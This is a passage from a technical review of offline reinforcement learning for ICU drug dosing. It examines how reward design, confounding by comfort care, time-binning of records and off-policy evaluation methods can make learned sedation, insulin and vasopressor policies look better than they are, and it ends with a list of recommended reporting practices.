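Romero-Hernández and Camara then compared each policy with what clinicians did in the one-fifth of stays they had held back. For each drug and hour, they divided the gap between the two doses by the largest recorded dose of that drug. They averaged these gaps over each stay and subtracted the result from 1 to get an agreement score. Both policies stayed close to the clinicians on average. Higher agreement with the pain-only policy went with higher mortality (a rank correlation of 0.119, on a scale from −1 to +1), while higher agreement with the joint policy went with lower mortality (−0.316). Higher agreement with either policy went with less pain.

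The two policies differed most for patients with many existing illnesses. As the burden of existing illness rose, the pain-only policy shifted towards opioids and away from propofol, compared with the clinicians' doses, while the joint policy did the opposite. Neither policy received diagnoses as input, so both must have inferred frailty from the patient's measurements and past doses.

This pattern could produce both correlations even if no dose affected anyone's survival. Suppose half the patients are robust and 5% of them die, while the other half are frail and 25% of them die, whatever drugs they receive. A policy that copies clinicians for the robust patients and departs from them for the frail ones will look protective, because agreement is high where mortality is low, even though the policy prevents no deaths. A policy with the opposite pattern will look deadly. The joint policy does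 depart further from clinicians for patients with more coexisting illnesses. It could also identify patients likely to die, because the network that summarises each patient's history was trained partly to predict death.

Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge that their correlations don't show causation, and that doctors' choice of drugs may reflect how ill the patient already was. The experiment does show that one term in the reward can reverse how a policy treats frail patients. That is reason enough to distrust a sedation policy whose reward leaves out survival, but the experiment doesn't estimate how many patients either policy would save or kill.

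The reward used to train a vasopressor policy determines how a death is weighed against other outcomes, such as a lower dose. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians interpret AI studies, examines the reward in the OVISS vasopressin study. That reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 when the norepinephrine dose falls, so before discounting, 20 reductions would cancel out a death. The guide warns that small, repeated rewards like this can add up and dominate the policy, and notes that the weights have no empirical basis.

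### Records that hide why a dose changed

When a patient is dying despite treatment, doctors and family may switch to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. Staff then reduce or stop the vasopressor. Lactate is often very high by that point, so some records show the dose falling as lactate rises. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, argue that software can wrongly learn this pattern as a treatment rule. A policy that had learned it would lower the dose just as a treatable patient got worse.

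Ren and Liao cite a review in which the share of intensive-care deaths involving withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%, so the size of the problem would depend heavily on the hospital. End-of-life decisions also vary between racial, ethnic and socioeconomic groups, so the harm could fall unevenly, as Ren and Liao point out.

MedDT and HCT-RL are two models trained on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using four-hour steps. MedDT is a decision transformer whose inputs include the previous doses of fluid and vasopressor. Ren and Liao designed HCT-RL without those inputs so that it can't simply copy the last dose. HCT-RL also uses conservative Q-learning and gives extra weight to doses that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. This is meant to reduce the influence of habits such as withdrawing treatment for comfort care, but it would increase that influence if withdrawal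 were rare among those patients.

MedDT scored better than HCT-RL on the standard measures. Its mean squared error in predicting the clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for HCT-RL. Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from old records, gave MedDT 65.3 and HCT-RL 63.4. The large gap in prediction error is unsurprising, because a patient's last dose predicts the next one well and only MedDT received it as an input.

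Ren and Liao then altered the patients' measurements and recorded how each model's doses changed. They ran three such audits, two of them also on MIMIC-IV.

| What they altered | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to creatinine, a marker of kidney function | Doses shifted by 0.060 on MIMIC-III and 0.062 on MIMIC-IV | Doses shifted by 0.032 and 0.003 |
| Lactate set at 15 levels, from 2 standard deviations below average to 5 above | Treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered (rank correlation −0.67) | Treatment rose steadily by about 10% (+1.00) |
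| MAP lowered alone, then lowered while heart rate and lactate rose | Similar vasopressor response in both cases on MIMIC-III; lower doses for the sicker patients on MIMIC-IV | Stronger response for the sicker patients on both |

The creatinine audit is the weakest because it counts any response to creatinine as a mistake, so a model that gave every patient the same dose would get a perfect score. Yet both models dose fluids, and failing kidneys are a reason to be careful with them.

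The lactate audit has the most alarming result, but it combines fluid and vasopressor into one measure of treatment intensity. Ren and Liao describe the fall in intensity as a reduction in vasopressor, although a reduction in fluid could also produce it. The result comes from one of five training runs and only from MIMIC-III. The blood-pressure audit measures vasopressor separately, so it is better evidence about that drug. On MIMIC-IV, MedDT gave less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heart rate and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

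One objection is that these patients couldn't exist. Raising lactate to 5 standard deviations above average for a day, while leaving blood pressure and blood acidity unchanged, creates a combination that may be absent from the model's training data, so its response might be a meaningless extrapolation. Ren and Liao concede that their method assumes each measurement can change independently. However, MedDT's treatment fell at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the extreme, which would be unexpected if only the most implausible patients caused the problem. MedDT also did badly in the blood-pressure audit, which changes three measurements together in a way that resembles worsening shock. A bedside system's response to implausible inputs matters in any case, because mislabelled samples and faulty sensors will produce some.

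HCT-RL's win is also suspect because Ren and Liao chose the audits and built the model to avoid the fault that the audits test for. The two models differ in their inputs, their training objective and their use of value estimates, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The audits also check the direction of a response rather than its size, so a model that gave everyone far too much norepinephrine would pass the lactate audit as long as the dose rose with lactate.

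The comfort-care explanation remains untested. One way to test it would be to remove the patients who switched to comfort care, retrain MedDT, and see whether the fall disappears. Ren and Liao say the records don't label these patients, but the AI Clinician team had already used a rough rule to exclude patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment. Ren and Liao based their data preparation on that team's work but don't say whether they kept the rule. If they did, many of the cases they blame for the fall were probably missing from the training data.

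Differences in severity can also lead a policy to recommend lower doses. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that sicker patients receive more vasopressor and die more often. Suppose the software can't tell 80 moderately ill patients from 20 very ill ones, so it puts them all in the same state. The moderately ill receive low doses and 10% die, while the very ill receive high doses and 50% die. The low dose then looks five times safer, and the policy recommends it for everyone in that state.

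That paper's remedy, which conflicts with Ren and Liao's, adds the last 12 hours of fluid and vasopressor to the patient's state. Two patients with the same measurements may be in very different condition if only one has received treatment. For example, a MAP of 65 is reassuring in a patient on no drug but not in one on a high dose of norepinephrine. HCT-RL's inputs leave out past doses, so it may fail to distinguish these two patients. Removing dose history makes copying harder but discards some of the best evidence of how ill a patient is.

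The argument against the standard scores holds even if the comfort-care explanation is wrong. Two models with similar estimated values responded in opposite ways to the same change in lactate, and the one that reduced treatment scored better on both standard measures. Ren and Liao describe the audits as a screen to keep models that fail from reaching patients, and say that models that pass still need testing in a prospective study.

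### Time steps that reverse cause and response

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined binning, which sorts a patient's record into equal time windows. Of the 50 studies they reviewed, 43 had used it. They chose insulin infusions as their example, which intensive-care staff adjust to keep blood glucose in range.

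A researcher who groups data into time windows has to decide which measurements to pair with each dose. If both come from the same window, some of the measurements will postdate the dose, so the software chooses the dose using data that already reflect part of its effect. The recommended fix is to pair each dose with measurements from the previous window, but this creates a different error, illustrated below with an invented patient.

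| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin (units/hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | 7.0 | 2 |
| 09:30 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 10:20 | 13.0 | 2 |
| 10:34 | | Nurse raises rate to 4 |
| 11:30 | 9.0 | 4 |
| 12:50 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 12:58 | | Nurse stops infusion |
| 13:20 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 13:50 | 8.8 | 0 |

The nurse acts sensibly both times, giving more insulin when glucose is too high and stopping it when glucose is too low. We can then average the same record over two-hour windows, weighting each insulin rate by how long it ran.

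| Window | Mean glucose | Mean insulin rate |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–10:00 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 10:00–12:00 | 11.0 | 3.4 |
| 12:00–14:00 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The software pairs each insulin rate with the glucose from the window before. In the resulting data, a patient with a normal glucose of 7.2 has their insulin rate raised to 3.4, and glucose then climbs to 11.0. The insulin rate then drops to 1.9 and glucose falls to 5.8, so insulin appears to raise blood glucose. A normal average also hides the low glucose reading of 3.4.

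Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in 12,238 patients from MIMIC-IV. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped insulin after a low reading, typically within 8 minutes. Binning the data into one-hour windows reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. The delays roughly explain this figure. If a reading comes at a random point in a window and a nurse responds 14 minutes later, the chance that both fall in the same one-hour window is 46/60, or 77%. For a four-hour window, it is 94%.

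To measure the harm, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies for some devices. Its 30 virtual patients were split into 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. A competent but imperfect controller stood in for the clinician, making decisions at random intervals between 10 minutes and two hours. The researchers prepared its records in several ways: with the original timing, as a separate decision every 10 minutes, and in two-hour and four-hour bins. They then trained policies by imitation, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, with 50 runs for each combination of method and data preparation, and tested them on the simulated patients.

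The two Q-learning methods did best with the original timing and beat the simulated clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. Imitation was not a safe fallback, since nearly all of its runs with binned data ended early when glucose reached an extreme (below 0.6 or above 33.3 mmol/L).

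Fitted Q-evaluation missed the problem, predicting returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies trained on binned data achieved. It learned from the same distorted records as the policies, so it repeated their mistakes. On data with the original timing, its estimates for the two Q-learning methods were fairly accurate.

The simulation can't show how much of the damage came from reversed events, because a policy trained on four-hour bins also learns to choose doses that will run for four hours. In the test, it had to make a new decision within two hours. Treating every 10 minutes as a separate decision caused no reversal but still reduced performance, even when the test used regular 10-minute decisions. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions give small errors more chances to build up.

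Their remedy is to keep the real intervals and include them in the calculation. If a dose runs for Δ time steps, the target for its value becomes

rewards earned during the interval + γ^Δ × value of the next state

If γ is 0.99 per 10-minute step, the next state's value is multiplied by 0.99³, or about 0.97, when a dose is held for 30 minutes, and by 0.99¹², or about 0.89, when it is held for two hours. Fixed-step training would use the same factor for both.

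*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) compared fixed-step and variable-interval training on 376,310 real insulin decisions from 12,209 intensive-care patients. It counted each glucose reading as a decision, even when the nurse then left the rate unchanged. The two training methods produced different policies from identical inputs. Implicit Q-learning with variable intervals had the highest estimated value, though that estimate is retrospective. The two versions discounted future rewards differently, by a factor of 0.95 per decision in one and 0.999 per minute in the other, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

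### From insulin to vasopressors and sedatives

The reversal depends only on timing, so it should affect any drug that staff adjust soon after a reading. It could be more common for norepinephrine than for insulin. If a nurse responds five minutes after a fall in blood pressure, there is about a 98% chance that both events land in the same four-hour window.

The 60% loss and the inflated estimates show that the problem can be serious, but they don't predict its size for another drug. The virtual patients had diabetes rather than shock, and the intervals between decisions were random. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in a real unit the timing depends on clinicians' judgement of the patient. A nurse who checks every five minutes is probably worried, and binning removes that clue as well.

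*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) is the closest test with vasopressors. Sun and Tang trained policies for fluids and vasopressors on 18,377 stays, using steps of one, two, four and eight hours, all too long for titration. They judged the one- and two-hour policies the best and most stable overall, but the differences were small. On four-hour records, their more stable set of policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9 across all four step sizes, on a scale where 100 means that every patient survives. Clinicians scored 94.1. These scores are retrospective estimates from binned data, and estimates of this kind were far too optimistic in the insulin simulation.

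Less is known about sedatives. Romero-Hernández and Camara used hourly steps, so their policies could also have learned from events in reversed order. How often this happens depends on how soon nurses change the infusion rate after scoring pain or sedation, and the insulin study gives no figure for that.

The variable-interval remedy may also be harder to apply to these drugs. A glucose test gives a natural moment to record a decision, even when the nurse changes nothing. Arterial pressure readings come far too often for each to count as a decision, so researchers would have to work out when a nurse considered the norepinephrine rate and chose to leave it alone. Sedation scores mark decisions more clearly, but nurses also respond to agitation between scores.

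Even if the training data records timing correctly, a policy can still be unsafe between decisions. According to *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026), safety constraints in reinforcement learning usually apply only when the software makes a decision. A MAP of 66 at 10:00 and 11:00 passes both checks, even if it fell to 45 at 10:30. With an advisory system, a nurse would probably hear the monitor's alarm and act. A closed-loop controller that made hourly decisions would keep infusing at the 10:00 rate unless a separate safeguard or a person intervened.

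## What can old records say about a policy nobody has used?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would do under a new policy, using records of patients treated by clinicians. Methods of this kind, such as fitted Q-evaluation, produced the estimates that did not reveal the faults described in the last section. Some methods search the records for patients who received the doses the policy would have chosen. Others train a model to predict how patients would have responded to those doses.

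Both approaches need support, meaning that clinicians sometimes gave the policy's doses to similar patients. They also assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Researchers can check support by counting such cases. But no statistical test can verify the second assumption, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. People who know how clinicians choose doses have to judge whether it holds.

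### Counting the patients who match

Suppose a hospital has records of ten dosing decisions for each of 1,000 patients with sepsis. The new policy is deterministic, so it recommends one dose in each state, and clinicians gave that dose 70% of the time. If agreement at one decision doesn't affect agreement at the next, about 28 patients (0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%) received the recommended dose at all ten decisions.

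If six of the 28 died, the estimated mortality under the policy is 21.4%. One more death would make it 25%, a rise of 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval around six deaths runs from about 10% to 40%. If mortality under the clinicians was 20%, these records are consistent with the policy either halving it or doubling it.

*Importance sampling* turns this matching into a formula:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Π [π(aₜ|sₜ) ÷ μ(aₜ|sₜ)]

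N is the number of patients and Gᵢ is patient i's return. For each decision, π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose, and μ is the probability that clinicians would. The weight wᵢ is the product of π/μ over all decisions in the patient's stay. For a deterministic policy, π is 1 when the doses match and 0 when they don't, so one mismatch makes the patient's weight zero. If μ is 0.7 for each of ten decisions, a patient whose doses all match has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.7¹⁰, and so counts as about 35 patients.

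With correct probabilities and full support, this estimate is right on average, but it can be impossible in any one dataset. If 33 patients happened to match instead of 28 and all of them lived, the estimated survival rate would be 33 × 35.4 ÷ 1,000, or 117%.

*Weighted importance sampling* prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

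The estimate always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is biased in small samples. The bias shrinks as the number of matching patients grows. With only one matching patient, the estimated mortality must be either 0% or 100%.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting. A common formula is (Σw)² ÷ Σw². For 28 patients with equal weights it gives 28, but if one patient's weight is ten times each of the others, it gives about 11. Gottesman and colleagues use a simpler version, the number of patients whose weight isn't zero.

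Researchers tested a sepsis policy built much like the AI Clinician and found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 time steps, against 13 for the whole group, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the clinicians' doses to differ from the policy's. The researchers then tried the deterministic policy closest to normal practice, which always picks the clinicians' most common dose. It matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout.

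Titration makes the problem worse because it involves far more decisions. Keeping 28 of 1,000 patients over 72 hourly decisions would require the policy and the clinicians to agree about 95% of the time. With a decision every two minutes for a day, they would have to agree 99.5% of the time. Shorter time steps reduce the timing errors described earlier but leave fewer matching patients. A closed-loop controller whose doses differed noticeably from the nurses' would have almost no matching patients.

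Researchers have several ways to keep more patients in the calculation:

- **Allow several doses.** A policy that gives some probability to more than one dose matches more records. For one such policy, *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 90% of the weights were above zero. Many of those could still be tiny, so that figure alone doesn't establish a large effective sample.
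- **Weight each reward separately.** Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made before it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay, as they could for blood pressure. It does little when the only reward is survival at the end.
- **Cap the largest weights.** This steadies the estimate but introduces bias, because it shrinks the contribution of patients who represent many others.

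Hospitals also don't record μ, the probability that clinicians would have given each dose, so researchers have to estimate it. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) estimated it from the 100 most similar cases. Small errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. If the estimate is 0.63 and the true probability is 0.70 at each of ten decisions, the patient's importance weight comes out 2.9 times too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels this error only if it is the same for every patient, but clinicians' choices may well be harder to predict for the sickest patients.

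### Predicting how patients would respond

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for whole matching stays. It trains a model Q on every recorded step, using the target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and π(s′) is the dose the new policy would give in that state. Fitted Q-evaluation uses π(s′) to compute the targets, whereas Q-learning uses the highest-valued next dose. The software fits the model to these targets, uses it to compute better targets, and repeats. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' first states, s₀.

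All 1,000 patients in the example would contribute, so the estimate usually varies much less than one from 28 patients. It can still be wrong. If clinicians almost never gave π(s′) in some state, the model must extrapolate its value, and the error spreads as it does in Q-learning. The model also assumes that the state captures everything relevant about the patient's history.

Gottesman and colleagues show how optimistic predictions can become. They tested a related method, which models how patients move between states and computes the policy's value from that model. Their scale ran from −100 to +100, with a discount factor of 0.95. Clinicians scored about 30, and a policy that saved every patient without changing the length of stay would score about 50. The learned policy's estimated score was about 70, which would require it to prevent every death and roughly halve the length of stay.

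A model can reproduce past results and still fail this way. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues report that their simulated patients had a mortality of 22.47% under the clinicians' policy, compared with an actual mortality of 22.5%. The match shows that the model describes the average result of usual care, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for doses that clinicians rarely gave, which are the ones that matter for a new policy.

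Pei and colleagues evaluated their language-model policy with three fitted Q-evaluation models, trained from different random starting points and kept separate from the model that selected the doses. This sensible precaution makes a policy less likely to earn a high score by exploiting errors in its evaluator. However, a fact missing from the records would be unavailable to all of these models.

*Doubly robust estimation* starts with a model's prediction and corrects it using recorded outcomes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a version that works backwards from a patient's last decision:

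Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

The hats mark the model's predictions, and ρₜ is the ratio π ÷ μ for one decision. The part in square brackets is the model's error in predicting what happened.

Suppose 100 patients each face a single dosing decision. The model predicts 80% survival with the policy's dose, but the true figure is 70%. Clinicians chose this dose 20% of the time, so 20 patients received it, each with a ratio of 5, and 14 of them survived. Each survivor adds 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 to the correction, and each death adds 5 × (0 − 0.8) = −4. The total is −10, or −0.1 per patient, which lowers the estimate to the correct 70%.

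The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are right. Unmeasured confounding can make both wrong. The corrections can also vary wildly because the probability ratios multiply over a long stay. In the sepsis test by Gottesman and colleagues, the unweighted estimators, including this one, produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A weighted version gave plausible values but kept some of the model's upward bias.

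### When the methods disagree

In that test, the learned policy appeared better than the clinicians when evaluated with the weighted doubly robust method. It showed no clear advantage on the same records with weighted importance sampling, which didn't use the optimistic model.

*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) found a similar split between estimators when comparing two simple rules for sepsis, always giving intravenous fluid and never giving it. On a severity score where lower is better, one estimator put them at 66.3 and 67.2, with heavily overlapping intervals. Another, designed for records that omit some treatments, put them at 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that didn't overlap, so the second result alone would seem to settle which rule is better.

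*EHR-MPC* (2026) argues that agreement between a simulation and an importance-sampling estimate is stronger evidence than either alone. That's reasonable for errors that affect only one of them. But if the records don't show which patients moved to comfort care, both can be wrong in the same direction.

A policy's score also depends on the choice of reward. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings, using 1,118 admissions of patients with COVID-19. They evaluated each model with and without a limit on how far it could change the settings, which made 138,240 policies. Of these, 17,182 scored well, but 44% of those no longer did when the team changed the weights on short-term measurements and final outcomes. A policy that scores well under only one weighting is a poor choice for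 treating patients, since nobody knows the correct weights.

Choosing the best score among many policies also favours those that scored well by luck. If 500 policies all had a true mortality of 20%, and each were judged on a different group of 28 matching patients, about one would show no deaths by luck alone. Real candidates share many of the same patients, so luck would vary less between them, but the bias would remain. The AI Clinician team also chose among 500 policies. Selecting on a cautious estimate and then testing in a second database reduces this problem, but neither step removes confounding that both databases share.

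The policy under evaluation can itself depend partly on chance. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patient measurements into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

### Policies that ought to lose

An easy way to test an estimator is to give it a policy known to be bad. Gottesman and colleagues tried one policy that chose treatments at random and another that never gave fluid or vasopressor. Under weighted importance sampling, never treating appeared to outperform every other policy, including the clinicians'.

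A never-treat policy matches only patients who received no treatment, and those patients were less ill. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients never needed either drug and 5% of them died, while 27% of the other 700 died. Overall mortality is 20.4%, but the estimate for never treating is 5%. In theory, very ill patients who went untreated should carry enormous weights and correct the estimate, but the records contain almost no such patients.

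*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes the same argument and avoids off-policy evaluation for its own sepsis policy. Records of the few critically ill patients who go untreated may also mislead, because their families may have decided to stop treatment.

The AI Clinician's own results contained this warning sign. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noted that in most of the AI Clinician's 500 model runs, giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. They argued that the method leaves out hard cases in which the software and the clinicians disagree. Deaths that occurred despite good care count against the clinicians, but may not count against the learned policy if it recommends a different treatment.

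Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, so nobody should compare it with the other estimates. They added that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give, whereas a policy that favoured untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment.

The reply convincingly shows that the AI Clinician isn't effectively a zero-drug policy. But the team also concedes that weighted importance sampling can judge a policy on an unrepresentative group of patients. A policy that gives more vasopressor could be judged on a different unrepresentative group. To answer the objection, the team would need to show how many patients carried most of the weight and how ill they were. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, three of the AI Clinician's creators, had also co-written the 2018 paper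 that found an effective sample of 25, so the disagreement is more about how much this flaw mattered than whether it exists.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the system, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressor. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equate to about 30% mortality, while 40% of the group had died. But the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose MAP stayed below 65 mmHg for hours.

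Komorowski and colleagues objected that the model was different and had been trained on different patients, and that one chosen example proves little. They also noted that the patient's real clinicians had tolerated a MAP of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor, which suggests the case was unusual. These are fair objections to using the example against the AI Clinician itself, but the example still illustrates that a policy can have a high estimated value while giving advice that most doctors would question.

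These problems extend beyond one system. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records, varying the estimator, the reward and other choices. In some settings, random policies scored higher than those produced by reinforcement learning. Many studies leave out such baselines, so their readers can't tell whether a random policy would have scored just as well.

### Why agreement with the policy is weaker evidence

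Some papers skip these estimators and report that patients did better when their doctors' doses happened to match the policy's. Komorowski and colleagues reported this for the AI Clinician, but the finding covers only the patients whose doses matched and doesn't establish what would have happened if the others had received the recommended doses. Importance sampling also uses matching patients, but it reweights them in a way that is meant to represent everyone.

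Researchers often plot mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses. If the policy is good, they expect a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a random policy and a never-treat policy, and both produced a U. In the vasopressor plot, the curves for these two policies and the learned policy were indistinguishable.

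For the never-treat policy, the gap is the dose the patient received. Mortality is lowest at a gap of zero because sicker patients receive higher doses. The other curves look similar because of how the team grouped the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the middle of every group except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the highest level, the gap is again roughly the dose the patient received.

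Averaging can also hide mistakes, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge about their own plot. A patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little has an average gap of zero, which appears on the plot as perfect agreement.

Statistical adjustment can help with recorded differences between patients. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses regression to relate outcomes to disagreement with each policy, because its policies had different rewards and estimated values on different reward scales can't be compared directly. The result is still an association, and regression can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as a family's decision.

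*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. After correction for confounding, the estimated benefit was about 2% of the smallest change in disability that matters to patients. The study had enough data to detect a benefit about twice that size. More than 80% of recent patients with atrial fibrillation already received the recommended drugs, so there may have been little left to improve. Vasopressor practice varies more, so there is more room for improvement, but doctors also have more reasons to treat similar-looking patients differently.

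### What the records leave blank

Support diagnostics measure how far a policy departs from the records. Wu and colleagues report that their policy's first choice matched the clinicians' dose 47% of the time and that about 5% of its choices were outside the range the records support. If these unsupported choices were spread randomly across decisions, about 40% of patients with ten decisions would receive at least one. A diagnostic averaged over decisions can therefore hide how many patients are exposed.

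The ICU-Sepsis benchmark shows how much gaps in old records can matter. It turns MIMIC-III records into a simulated intensive care unit with 713 patient states and 25 treatments, so that researchers can calculate any policy's survival rate exactly, though only for the simulation. The benchmark estimates a treatment's effect in a given state only if clinicians gave it there more than 20 times. That is true of 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, about one in eight, and the designers had to invent the effects of the rest.

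By default, an unsupported treatment behaves like the average of the supported treatments in the same state. The software also offers a harsher rule, under which any unsupported treatment leads to death. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, calculated how much the choice of rule matters. The table gives some of their results as survival rates, where 1 means everyone survives.

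| Policy | Unsupported treatments lead to death | Unsupported treatments act like the average | Highest value with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, supported treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, unrestricted | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
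| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Choosing treatments at random appears almost as good as following the clinicians under the averaging rule, but is estimated to kill nearly everyone under the death rule, and neither result comes from evidence about those treatments.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting both numbers as an interval. The death rule gives a true lower limit, since nothing can be worse than every unsupported treatment killing the patient. The averaging rule gives an upper limit only if using an unsupported treatment once, and then continuing with the policy, is no better than using the average supported treatment at that point. Alif and colleagues call this assumption *no hidden benefit*.

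One policy certifiably beats another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. In batch-constrained Q-learning, a method meant to stay close to recorded treatments, the restricted version has a value of 0.803, just above the unrestricted version's upper limit of 0.802. The restricted version wins, assuming there is no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, the unrestricted version could reach 0.838, and the result is undecided.

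Researchers can also calculate how much hidden benefit would overturn a result. The unrestricted version could gain at most 0.037 above its averaging-rule value, but a gain of 0.002, about 5% of that maximum, would be enough to overturn its defeat. Alif and colleagues call this percentage the breakdown value, and a higher one means a sturdier conclusion.

One study compared policies from 20 learning methods on 50 simulated datasets. Where at least one policy in a pair used unsupported treatments, only 6.6% of comparisons held without the assumption. With it, 46.3% held, but half of the results that needed the assumption failed at 9% or less of the possible hidden benefit. Across all pairs, 53.5% of comparisons held without the assumption. This share is much higher because many of those pairs never use an unsupported treatment.

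The assumption is plausible when clinicians avoid a treatment because they know it is harmful. It is much harder to justify when researchers are looking for benefits in treatments that clinicians neglect, because the old records can't show whether those benefits exist.

Without the assumption, no policy in the study can be certified as better than the clinicians, whose survival rate could be as high as 0.892. That upper limit is partly due to information missing from the benchmark. A real hospital knows how many of its patients survived, so it can measure its clinicians' results directly, though it can't do the same for the new policy.

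Alif and colleagues also tested the method on a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. When they gave it the exact effects of supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct, including 41,907 that relied on no hidden benefit. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, as a real study must, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong. Hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the error rate to 43.7% in one test. Intervals wide enough to cover the estimation error with statistical guarantees spanned almost the whole range of possible values and certified nothing.

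The 6.6% figure for ICU-Sepsis is calculated as if the estimated effects of supported treatments were exact, so it probably overstates how many comparisons are secure. A treatment with only 21 records counts as supported, but one more or one fewer death among 21 patients would change its estimated mortality by nearly 5 percentage points.

### What a retrospective report should contain

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, suggest three questions for readers. Did the software have all the information that influenced treatment? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Will the policy behave as intended with future patients? For an infusion policy, a report that lets readers answer them would include:

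1. The effective sample size, alongside the number of patients in the database. It should describe how ill the heavily weighted patients were and how long they stayed, since 25 short stays can't represent 3,855 patients.
2. The share of patients who would receive at least one poorly supported dose, with separate figures for the sickest patients. The report should state how many records count as support.
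3. Estimates from both a matching method and a predictive model, with intervals and the distribution of the weights, using data that keep the original event times where possible.
4. The same estimates for random treatment, no treatment, the clinicians' most common dose, and a policy that imitates clinicians. If no treatment wins in patients with septic shock, readers should distrust the estimator.
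5. Results under several reasonable rewards, and the number of policies the team tried before choosing one.
6. An interval for the effects of unsupported doses, with the amount of hidden benefit that would reverse the main conclusion. Estimation error and missing patient information need separate analyses, because this interval covers neither.
7. A list, made with bedside clinicians, of influences on dosing that the records miss, such as suspected bleeding or a move to comfort care. Clinicians should also review cases where the policy differs most from what they did.
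8. The intended use, advisory or closed-loop. The estimates assume that patients receive every dose the policy chooses, at the intervals used in the data.

A good report could justify further testing of a small change to existing practice, the kind of change for which Gottesman and colleagues think retrospective data are most reliable. It can't establish that the policy is safe to use. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a study of children on artificial heart and lung support, says of its own policy that neither fitted Q-evaluation nor agreement with past clinicians establishes benefit or safety.

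## How strong is the evidence for learned vasopressor policies?

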